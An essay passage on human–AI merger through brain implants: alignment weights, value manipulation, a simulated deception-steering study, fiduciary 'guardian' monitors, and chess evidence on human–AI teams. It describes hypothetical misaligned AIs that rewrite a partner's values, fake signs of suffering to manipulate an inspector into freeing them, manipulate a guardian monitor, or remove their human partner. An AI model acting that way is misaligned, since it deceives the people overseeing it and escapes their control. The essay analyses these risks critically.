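Partial alignment could therefore keep a merger stable while the AI was likely to fail. As the AI became more capable, its chance of success, s, would presumably rise, and at 0.99 even the second AI would make the attempt. An AI that counted the person's removal as a serious loss in itself would be much safer, but such an AI would probably be fairly safe even without a link to her brain.

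The AI also might not be a maximizer. Many people would gain from a rich relative's death but never consider murder. An AI with similar scruples could live with a human partner indefinitely, though niplav notes that nobody has worked out exactly how to specify such an agent. Here again, the safety would come from the AI's character rather than from the merger.

A more promising reply is that engineers could build an AI that lacks part of a mind and have a person supply that part. In one version niplav describes, the AI plans only for the short term and people with BCIs do all the long-term planning, where misaligned aims would be most likely to show. There would then be no complete AI to remove them. This is closer to the brain's division of labour than joining a person to a complete AI. But the AI would have to be very good at carrying out plans without forming long-term plans of its own,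 and the people would have to rely on information it had selected for them.

Merging might also be worthwhile after somebody had solved alignment, because an AI can be aligned with its owner and nobody else. Urban describes Musk's hope for billions of "human-AI symbiotes" who would make decisions about the future together, so that no small group could monopolise AI. This is a reasonable answer to the danger from other people, although personal AI systems on ordinary computers might spread power just as widely. Buterin's wish for people to keep a say in the future would also still be a reason to merge. Musk told Urban that living like the AI's house cat would be "a good outcome," but he would still rather merge.

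### Changing what people want

So far the human part has kept her own values and risked only losing control. An AI with write access could instead change her values and leave her in control.

The merged agent chooses the outcome with the highest value of w × H + (1 − w) × A. A high w protects human values only if H stays the same. For example, say the agent must choose between keeping a meadow and building a data centre on it. The person values the meadow at 10 and the data centre at 2, while the AI values them at 0 and 10. With w at 0.9, the meadow scores 9 and the data centre scores 2.8, so the agent keeps the meadow.

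If the AI adjusts the person's feelings until she values the meadow at 4 and the data centre at 6, the meadow scores 3.6 and the data centre 6.4. The AI gets the outcome it wanted even though she keeps nine-tenths of the weight. It would get the same outcome if w were 1.

Her agreement would be sincere, and she could probably give reasons for it. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses a similar case of someone brainwashing a good person into doing something bad. The brainwashed person still has beliefs and desires and acts on them intentionally, so Richter allows that she acts autonomously in carrying out the plan, although people would not hold her morally responsible for it.

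This makes the feeling of unity that Musk describes hard to interpret. Urban explains that when the AI solved a problem, the person would say "I got it," just as hungry people don't say that their limbic system is hungry. A disagreement with the AI would feel like arguing with oneself. Urban found this hard to imagine until one night it made sense and he felt that the AI would be fully him, but by the next day he had lost the idea. An AI with write access could perhaps make that feeling permanent. His conviction that "the AI is me" would then be evidence that the AI could produce convictions, but not evidence of whose values were in charge.

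Urban worries about write access, but he has hackers in mind. He warns that a hacker might change a person's vote through an implant without the person finding out, and he predicts a giant "brain security" industry. Such an industry might keep hackers out, but it would be less useful against an AI that the customer had chosen to connect to.

People already change one another's minds by talking. niplav argues that direct access to the brain would be more dangerous because our ancestors had long experience of manipulative talk, but nothing prepared the brain for an adversary that could act on its neurons. Limiting the AI to a few regions might not contain it, since the brain isn't divided into neat modules. Read-only access would rule out this kind of attack, but the AI could still manipulate anyone who inspected it. niplav imagines an AI that changes its internal workings so that the inspector's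 tools seem to show signs of suffering, in order to persuade her to set it free.

### A simulated takeover

Researchers can't ethically let a hostile AI loose on somebody's brain. In *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, a team at the MIT Media Lab used a language model in place of the person. Another program, which they call an AI-Symbiont, read and altered the model's internal activity. The project's code notes, *Simulating neural Integration*, describe the procedure for one trait, deception:

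1. The researchers gave a small model, Llama 3.2, pairs of opposite instructions, one encouraging deception and the other discouraging it. The average difference in its internal activity gave them a "direction" for deception.
2. They put the model in 20 scenarios, half with deceptive roles and half with honest ones.
3. In each scenario, the program detected which way the model leaned. It then pushed the activity further that way, pushed it the opposite way or left it alone.
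4. Another model, Claude, rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

Stimulation that went against the task did more harm than stimulation in line with it did good. The researchers suggest that the risks of misaligned stimulation in people may also be much larger than the benefits of aligned stimulation. That is a lot to infer about people from one small language model. The asymmetry may also have an ordinary explanation, because a model that already plays its role well has more room to get worse than to improve.

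The method is more informative than the result, because the program used the same direction to detect whether the model was being deceptive and to steer it. Long hopes that brain data could help an AI learn what people value. If it ever does so accurately, whoever holds the data may also learn a good deal about how to change those values, at least once devices for writing to the brain become precise enough.

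### What stimulation has done to patients

The best evidence from people comes from deep brain stimulation. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient who suddenly developed a strong preference for Cash's music after doctors began stimulating the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit. The change was mild, but it came about without anyone recommending the music.

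The wider evidence is mixed, but the most careful study is reassuring. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour, kindness or independence. The patients and their care partners, usually spouses, rated these traits before surgery and again six and twelve months later. The average rating rose. By six months, four patients had reported a meaningful decline in at least one trait, while 23 had reported a meaningful increase.

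*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* reports less comforting results from 17 patients with brain stimulators and 15 with pumps that deliver the drug levodopa. Patients and relatives reported that conscientiousness had fallen and neuroticism, a tendency towards negative feelings, had risen. Because the pumps don't stimulate the brain electrically, electrical stimulation alone probably doesn't explain the change. There isn't much other data to settle the matter. Of the 77 publications in the review *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and the like, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

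A stimulator has no aims, so none of this shows what an AI with write access would do. But Merner and colleagues' method is a good model for detecting a change in values. The patients recorded beforehand what they cared about, and somebody without an implant helped to judge whether they still cared about the same things.

Another check is to turn the device off and ask the person then, so that the answer is at least not a product of the stimulation. Richter discusses a man who became manic because of stimulation, and whom doctors judged unable to consent while it was on. In the original Dutch report of 2004, Leentjens and colleagues say they consulted him with the stimulator off. He chose to have it turned back on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital, because without it he was bedridden.

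People's feelings about their devices are a less reliable guide. An Australian woman with epilepsy had an implant that predicted her seizures. When the company that made it collapsed, surgeons removed the device, and she said they were "taking away a part of me." Some patients with Parkinson's disease, by contrast, have told researchers that brain stimulation made them feel like a robot or an electric doll. Neither kind of device had goals, so people can evidently feel at one with a machine, or under its control, even when it has none.

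### A duty of loyalty

The law already has rules for people with power that their clients can't easily check. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests before their own. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose building the same duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality into AI models that interpret brain signals. (The Meta study of sycophancy had a different Bhattacharjee as its first author.)

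Their main reason is that BCI users can't check how the AI has interpreted their neural activity. A typist can see a wrong word on the screen, but a BCI user can't inspect her own neurons, and the AI may act within milliseconds. It might learn to nudge her moods or choices in ways that improve its own performance scores. She might then explain the choice as her own, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

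Under the proposal, a separate "guardian" model would monitor the system. When a paralysed woman is about to reach for a cup with a robotic arm, for example, her brain starts preparing the movement before she is aware of deciding to make it. The system could use those early signals to make the arm more responsive, but it would have to wait for her conscious decision before moving it. It would also check regularly that its reading of her unconscious signals matched what she consciously intended, and recalibrate if they didn't match.

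These safeguards seem useful against honest mistakes and against companies that want to sell her things. They are weaker against a change in values, because they use her conscious intentions as the standard, and write access could alter those too. A dishonest trustee can steal a widow's money but usually can't change her wishes in this way.

The guardian could instead use a record of her values from before the merger. That would protect her from gradual manipulation, but it would also hold her to opinions she might later reject for good reasons. Few people at seventy would want to live by the values they wrote down at thirty. A misaligned AI would have the same motive to manipulate the guardian as to manipulate her, so the guardian would itself need to be trustworthy and hard to fool.

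### Would it be the same person?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether the person who chose to merge would still exist afterwards. This doubt would remain even if the AI were perfectly loyal.

Many supporters of merging think of the mind as something like software. On this view, a person survives as long as the pattern of information in her brain survives, whatever it runs on. Schneider points out that a radical enhancement changes the pattern. So by the supporters' own theory, a large enough upgrade might end her life and leave someone else with her memories. If her survival instead depends on her living brain, replacing it piece by piece with silicon looks no safer.

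Supporters could answer that people change enormously between the ages of five and fifty without ceasing to exist, so perhaps gradual enhancement is harmless. It may be, but there is no agreed account of how much change a person can survive, or how fast. Scholars don't agree on what a personality is either, according to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation*. Schneider recommends humility about these questions, which is sensible advice for anyone considering an operation that might be irreversible.

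A merged agent might give human values full weight even though the original person no longer existed. Or the person might survive but hold values she would once have hated, as some converts do. Intermarriage avoids the first problem because the spouses remain two people and their child is a third. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future might be content to be the merged agent's ancestor. But Musk's offer is that the AI would be you, so people who accept it for their own sake would need some reason to think they would survive the merger.

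## Whether a person with AI can compete with AI alone

Suppose a merger works as Musk hopes, so that the AI is loyal, the person survives, and w, the weight on human values, stays high. Somebody else can still run the same AI without a person. If the AI does better work alone, merged agents will lose customers, contracts or wars to it.

The argument that this will happen goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes better than people at some task.
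2. For a while, a person working with the AI still does better than the AI alone, because she catches some of its mistakes.
3. The AI keeps improving, so she catches fewer of them, but she needs as long as ever to understand what it has done.
4. Eventually her delays and her own mistakes cost more than her corrections are worth.
5. Firms, armies and other rivals that leave the person out then beat those that keep her.

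Therefore, wherever there is enough competition, merged agents lose ground to AI alone, even if they preserve human values perfectly.

How much the person slows the work down depends on how fast the AI is. Suppose an AI could do all of a task that would take a person ten hours, but the merged agent reserves one hour's worth for human judgement.

| Speed of the AI compared with a person | AI alone | Merged agent | How many times longer the merged agent takes |
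|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 hour | 1 hour 54 minutes | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 6 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 36 seconds | Just over 1 hour | 101 |

A delay that nearly doubles the time a task takes may be worth it to catch a serious mistake, but one that makes the task take a hundred times as long is much harder to justify. The LessWrong post *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence* applies this to programmers. Even a very good explanation of a complex idea takes a person time to understand, and firms under pressure will cut that time if they can.

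The delay matters much less where the rest of the work is slow. If a drug trial lasts six years, a week of human review lengthens it by about 0.3 per cent. I therefore expect people to keep a role longer in medicine and construction than in share trading or defence against hackers, where seconds matter.

### How long chess teams stayed ahead

Scott Alexander bases his version of the argument, published in Astral Codex Ten, on chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Alexander writes that for about ten years afterwards, teams of grandmasters and chess engines (programs that choose moves) could beat engines alone, but that the human now adds nothing. He expects a similar period for AI in general, in which people with AI outperform AI alone.

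He is broadly right about what happened, but the tournament records suggest that the teams stayed ahead for longer than ten years. Kasparov introduced computer-assisted chess in 1998 with a match in which both players had an engine, so it couldn't show whether a team was better than an engine alone. Freestyle tournaments, which began in the mid-2000s, gave better evidence because people could enter with any mixture of human and computer help. Amateurs who were good with chess software won the first big one, in 2005, ahead of grandmasters, so grandmasters weren't always the best partners.

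Arno Nickel reported the results of the next tournament, in 2006, in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. A team using a powerful chess machine called Hydra came first. Vasik Rajlich came second using Rybka, the engine he had written, and Rybka by itself came third. Adding a person helped, but not much. The organisers planned to give players more time in the following event so that people could contribute more.

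Kenneth Regan, a computer chess expert, has much more data. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and in a similar number of performances by computers alone. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choices most often, 85 were by the freestyle teams. But the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers', so their lead depends on the measure.

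The economist Tyler Cowen had promoted these teams as a model for future work, but he later had doubts. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he wrote that the best teams had beaten engines in ninety-minute games around 2008, but might no longer do so. People still seemed to help in games that allowed a day for each move.

The following year's evidence was slightly more favourable to people. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives interim results from a tournament with thirty entrants, in which each player had ninety minutes plus fifteen seconds a move. Human–engine teams had won 24 games against engines playing alone, lost 13 and drawn 59, which is about 56 per cent of the points. But the teams had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played each colour equally often and scored at the same rates with each, they would have taken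 about 54 per cent. And if the two sides had been equally strong, chance would have split the 37 decisive games at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

A human–engine team also won the whole tournament, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). But most entrants were teams, so this is weak evidence. In a similar event in 2017, an engine playing alone came first, and the best team came third.

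At these speeds, people probably stopped helping between about 2014 and 2017, seventeen to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. That is closer to twice Alexander's figure, though nobody ran a clean enough test to date the change precisely.

### What the human players did

Players helped by comparing engines that disagreed, choosing between moves that an engine rated equally, and deciding which positions deserved more time. Nickel describes a 2014 game in which Erdogan Günes, playing Black, missed a winning queen check because he trusted engines that rated the position a draw. In later tests, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to start favouring the check. When somebody entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute.

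A person could therefore help by making the engine analyze moves it had discarded. But people also pressed the wrong buttons, misread the analysis and used up time, while an engine alone could keep calculating during its opponent's turn. As engines improved, they discarded fewer good moves, so people had fewer chances to help but still made mistakes and used up time.

Choosing which chess engine to believe once seemed to require human judgement, and Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) recalls that this was often the person's main contribution. Engines have since become different enough for the choice to matter again, but programs have taken over that job too.

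### Games with days for each move

People should remain useful longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, insists that they still matter. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) describes sacrifices that an engine rated as good only after he had made it examine the consequences. He calls it a fantasy that anybody with Stockfish on a laptop can draw against the top players, and attributes the many draws to those players' skill and patience in using their machines.

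The chess blogger Tartajubow (2025) drew two games against an International Master (the title below grandmaster) while testing an engine. That is one player's experience, and the opponent wasn't a world champion. Still, 119 of the 136 games in the championship that Edwards won were draws, and human error decided some of the rest. Before strong engines, winners could finish far ahead. Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship by three points.

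A commenter in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counts 126 draws and no decisive games in the 33rd championship. The comment is unverified, so I wouldn't rely on the exact number. But if it is nearly right, the results no longer show any difference between a brilliant human partner and a mediocre one.

Near-universal draws don't prove that the people add nothing. Engines with no human partner don't compete for this title, so there is no direct comparison, and excellent teams would also draw if both sides played almost perfectly. Alexander thinks chess has reached the stage that Gwern calls "ultrahuman". The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Gwern's distinction between "superhuman" AI, which beats the best person but perhaps not the best person with the best tool, and "ultrahuman" AI, whose results nobody can improve. Chess AI is clearly at least superhuman and probably ultrahuman. A merger can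 make an agent more competitive only if the AI is still at the superhuman stage.

### Teams outside chess

Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so people might remain useful for longer in less structured work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and compared each human–AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

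On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. It usually did better than the person alone, so a user can truthfully report that AI helps her even though it would do better without her. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This supports the argument's central step, since we would expect this pattern if people often overrule an AI that is right.

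But most of these AI systems were much weaker than today's, and most of the experiments tested decisions, such as whether a review was fake. Combinations did relatively better at creating things, though only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. The average is also weak evidence of what a well-designed team could do.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home.

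Users often left out details that the model needed, or failed to pick the right answer from its suggestions. The models did well alone because a doctor had already written down the symptoms. In real life, patients have to describe their own symptoms, so they can't be left out of the process, even though this result looks bad for human–AI teams. A better link between patient and model might therefore help a lot.

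Zöller and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, largely because people and models made different mistakes. This is the best evidence here that people can improve the work of AI that often outperforms them.

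The result is less encouraging for anyone who wants people to stay in charge, because the doctors only supplied opinions, which a program combined into a decision. The advantage also depends on doctors and models continuing to make different errors, and on the models still making some that a doctor would avoid.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have a strong reason to remove people from their own research if that makes it faster. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. The same month, OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

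Both companies were describing themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figures also measure different things, so they can't show which company has gone further. For example, an AI might lead a project and still need a person's help twice a day. OpenAI's figure is a fairly good sign that people still contribute to long tasks, but it doesn't show how many tasks would have succeeded without the intervention, or whether the person corrected a serious mistake or just supplied a password.

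Anthropic's figure is more worrying for anyone waiting for an implant. If the ratings are even roughly consistent, the change took six months. People who are useful now could stop being so before a BCI company finishes one clinical trial.

### Would mergers arrive in time?

Alexander doubts that a true merger, in which AI rewires most of the brain, will be possible until long after people have stopped adding anything to what AI can do alone. Observer reports that Merge Labs expects its effort to take decades. A generous reading of the chess record suggests that people might be able to help with general intellectual work for about twenty years. If that period began in 2026, it would end in 2046, and the merger Kurzweil predicts for 2045 would be useful for about a year.

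In other fields, the period in which a person can still improve on AI alone may be shorter than twenty years. In Go, a program first beat one of the best players in a match in 2016. By the following year, its successors were so far ahead that it is hard to see what a professional could have added. The teams that improved chess engines were also fairly small, whereas companies are spending enormous sums on AI in general.

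Kenta Kitamura's model in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* supports niplav's point that a BCI gives people only a fixed advantage, which AI eventually outgrows. Let Φ_H be the amount of information that an unaided brain can process. The model assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially:

Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0)e^(kt)

where k is the growth rate. AI draws level with the brain at time t₁. A BCI then lets the person add machine processing, with no upper limit on the machine. But Kitamura also assumes that a person consents to a decision only if the processing that makes her consent valid happens in her own brain, and that she can't exchange more information with the machine than her brain can handle. So there is a ceiling on what she can genuinely agree to, however powerful the machine is. AI alone reaches that ceiling at a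 later time, t₂.

Kitamura doesn't estimate how long this gives people. If the ceiling is m times the brain's natural capacity, AI has to grow by a factor of m between the two dates, so

t₂ − t₁ = ln(m) / k

which is the number of doublings in m multiplied by the time each doubling takes. If AI doubled in ability every year, a ceiling four times as high as the natural brain's would give people two years. To get thirty years, the ceiling would have to be about a billion times as high. And the period starts when AI overtakes the brain, whether or not anyone has an implant by then.

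These are assumptions rather than measurements. Intelligence isn't really a single quantity, and Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how fast augmentation itself would improve. I do find the ceiling on consent useful. A merged agent could stay competitive after t₂ by letting its machine part decide things that the person hasn't understood. Similarly, a chess player who plays whatever the engine suggests would do almost as well as an engine alone, but she would no longer be choosing the moves.

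Kitamura proposes getting past the ceiling by adding brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, with or without a BCI. In the model, they can grow without limit and count as part of the person's brain, although larger ones pose a greater risk to her identity. I doubt this solves the problem. New tissue wouldn't contain her values just because it was biological, and nothing in the model explains why its processing should count as her consent when a chip's doesn't. Living neurons would also still be slow.

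Human–AI teams avoid much of the timing problem because they already exist. Even if they outperform AI alone for only a few years, they could use those years to make AI safer, and the results might last after people stopped being useful. But merging would then be a temporary help with alignment, and people would still depend on separate AI afterwards.

### The AIs that stay outside

Even if good implants arrive in time, the people and AIs that merge can't make promises for anyone else. If all the marriages at Susa had been happy, they would still have joined only some officers' families, not the two peoples. Alexander imagines a few eccentric rich people merging in the far future and ending up slightly less far behind AI than everybody else, who would gain little from it.

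Partial participation might still reduce the danger. Imagine 1,000 separate AI systems, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them does is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37 per cent

If 900 of the systems merged with people and became perfectly safe, the chance would rise to 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. This calculation assumes that the systems' risks are independent, but copies of one model share its aims and weaknesses. If the 100 systems left outside were the most capable ones, or all had the same fault, the 900 mergers might make hardly any difference.

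Competition also gives people a reason to leave the most capable systems outside. A company that keeps a human partner in every important decision pays for the delay, while the benefits of a safer world go partly to its rivals. Each company might sincerely prefer that everybody kept the human partner and still remove its own. (An AI with its own aims may want to remove her too, but this pressure would exist even if every AI was obedient.)

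People who can't or won't merge also have reason to worry that merged people could become a new ruling group, with human values that favour other merged people. Norman lords were human too, but that did little to help the villeins who worked their land.

### What could keep people involved

People may remain essential where success depends on what people think, because even if an AI does the work better, somebody still has to decide whether the result is good. The LessWrong post on chess notes that audiences still prefer to watch people play, even though engines play better. The same may be true of live music, close friendship or a jury's verdict.

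I think this is an exception to the bottleneck argument, but it leaves people a smaller role than merger proposals promise. A diner has power over the menu as long as the restaurant needs her money. If AI-run firms mainly traded with each other, they could ignore what she liked. An AI might also learn to predict her verdict so well that asking her seemed a waste of time, though the firm would discover its errors only if it still asked her sometimes.

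Laws can reserve decisions for people even when this is inefficient. In 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Since 2018 the European Union's data protection law has given people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Such laws weaken the competitive argument within their territory because a rival can't legally gain an advantage by removing people from these decisions.

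A law can require a manager to approve an AI's recommendations, but it is much harder to require her to think about them. If she has to approve 200 in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She might overrule the AI occasionally, or she might approve all 200. Banner registration under the Qing kept people officially Manchu after they had stopped speaking Manchu, and a law could similarly keep decisions officially human when AI is making them. Such laws protect people affected by particular decisions, but they don't stop a foreign company or army from using AI alone.

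Governments could instead limit AI. If they kept it below the level at which people stop adding anything, merged agents could remain competitive for as long as the limit lasted. The freestyle organisers had a similar option on a smaller scale, and planned longer games to give people more to do. They could do this easily because every entrant played on the same server, under the same clock. Limits on AI would have to bind competitors who have no common organiser, possibly for decades. Buterin doubts that any acceptable government could do this, so he can't easily rely on such limits to give mergers time.

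Buterin hopes instead that merged agents will only need to be good enough to defend themselves. They could be slower and less productive than AI alone and still survive, as many small countries survive beside large ones. Correspondence chess gives this some support, because a weaker player can draw by avoiding a losing mistake, and that seems to have become easier as everyone's engines improved.

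But an AI, unlike a chess player, can use what it gains in one contest to bring more resources to the next. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's strength to win, merged agents are safe only until AI alone is ten times stronger. Buterin's hope can last only if there are defences that hold however large the gap becomes.

Some defences work even against an opponent with far more computing power. A cheap laptop can encrypt a message so well that even an enormous data centre couldn't realistically find the key by trying every possible one. But attackers often get round encryption by tricking somebody who has the key, and in a merged agent that could be the human part.
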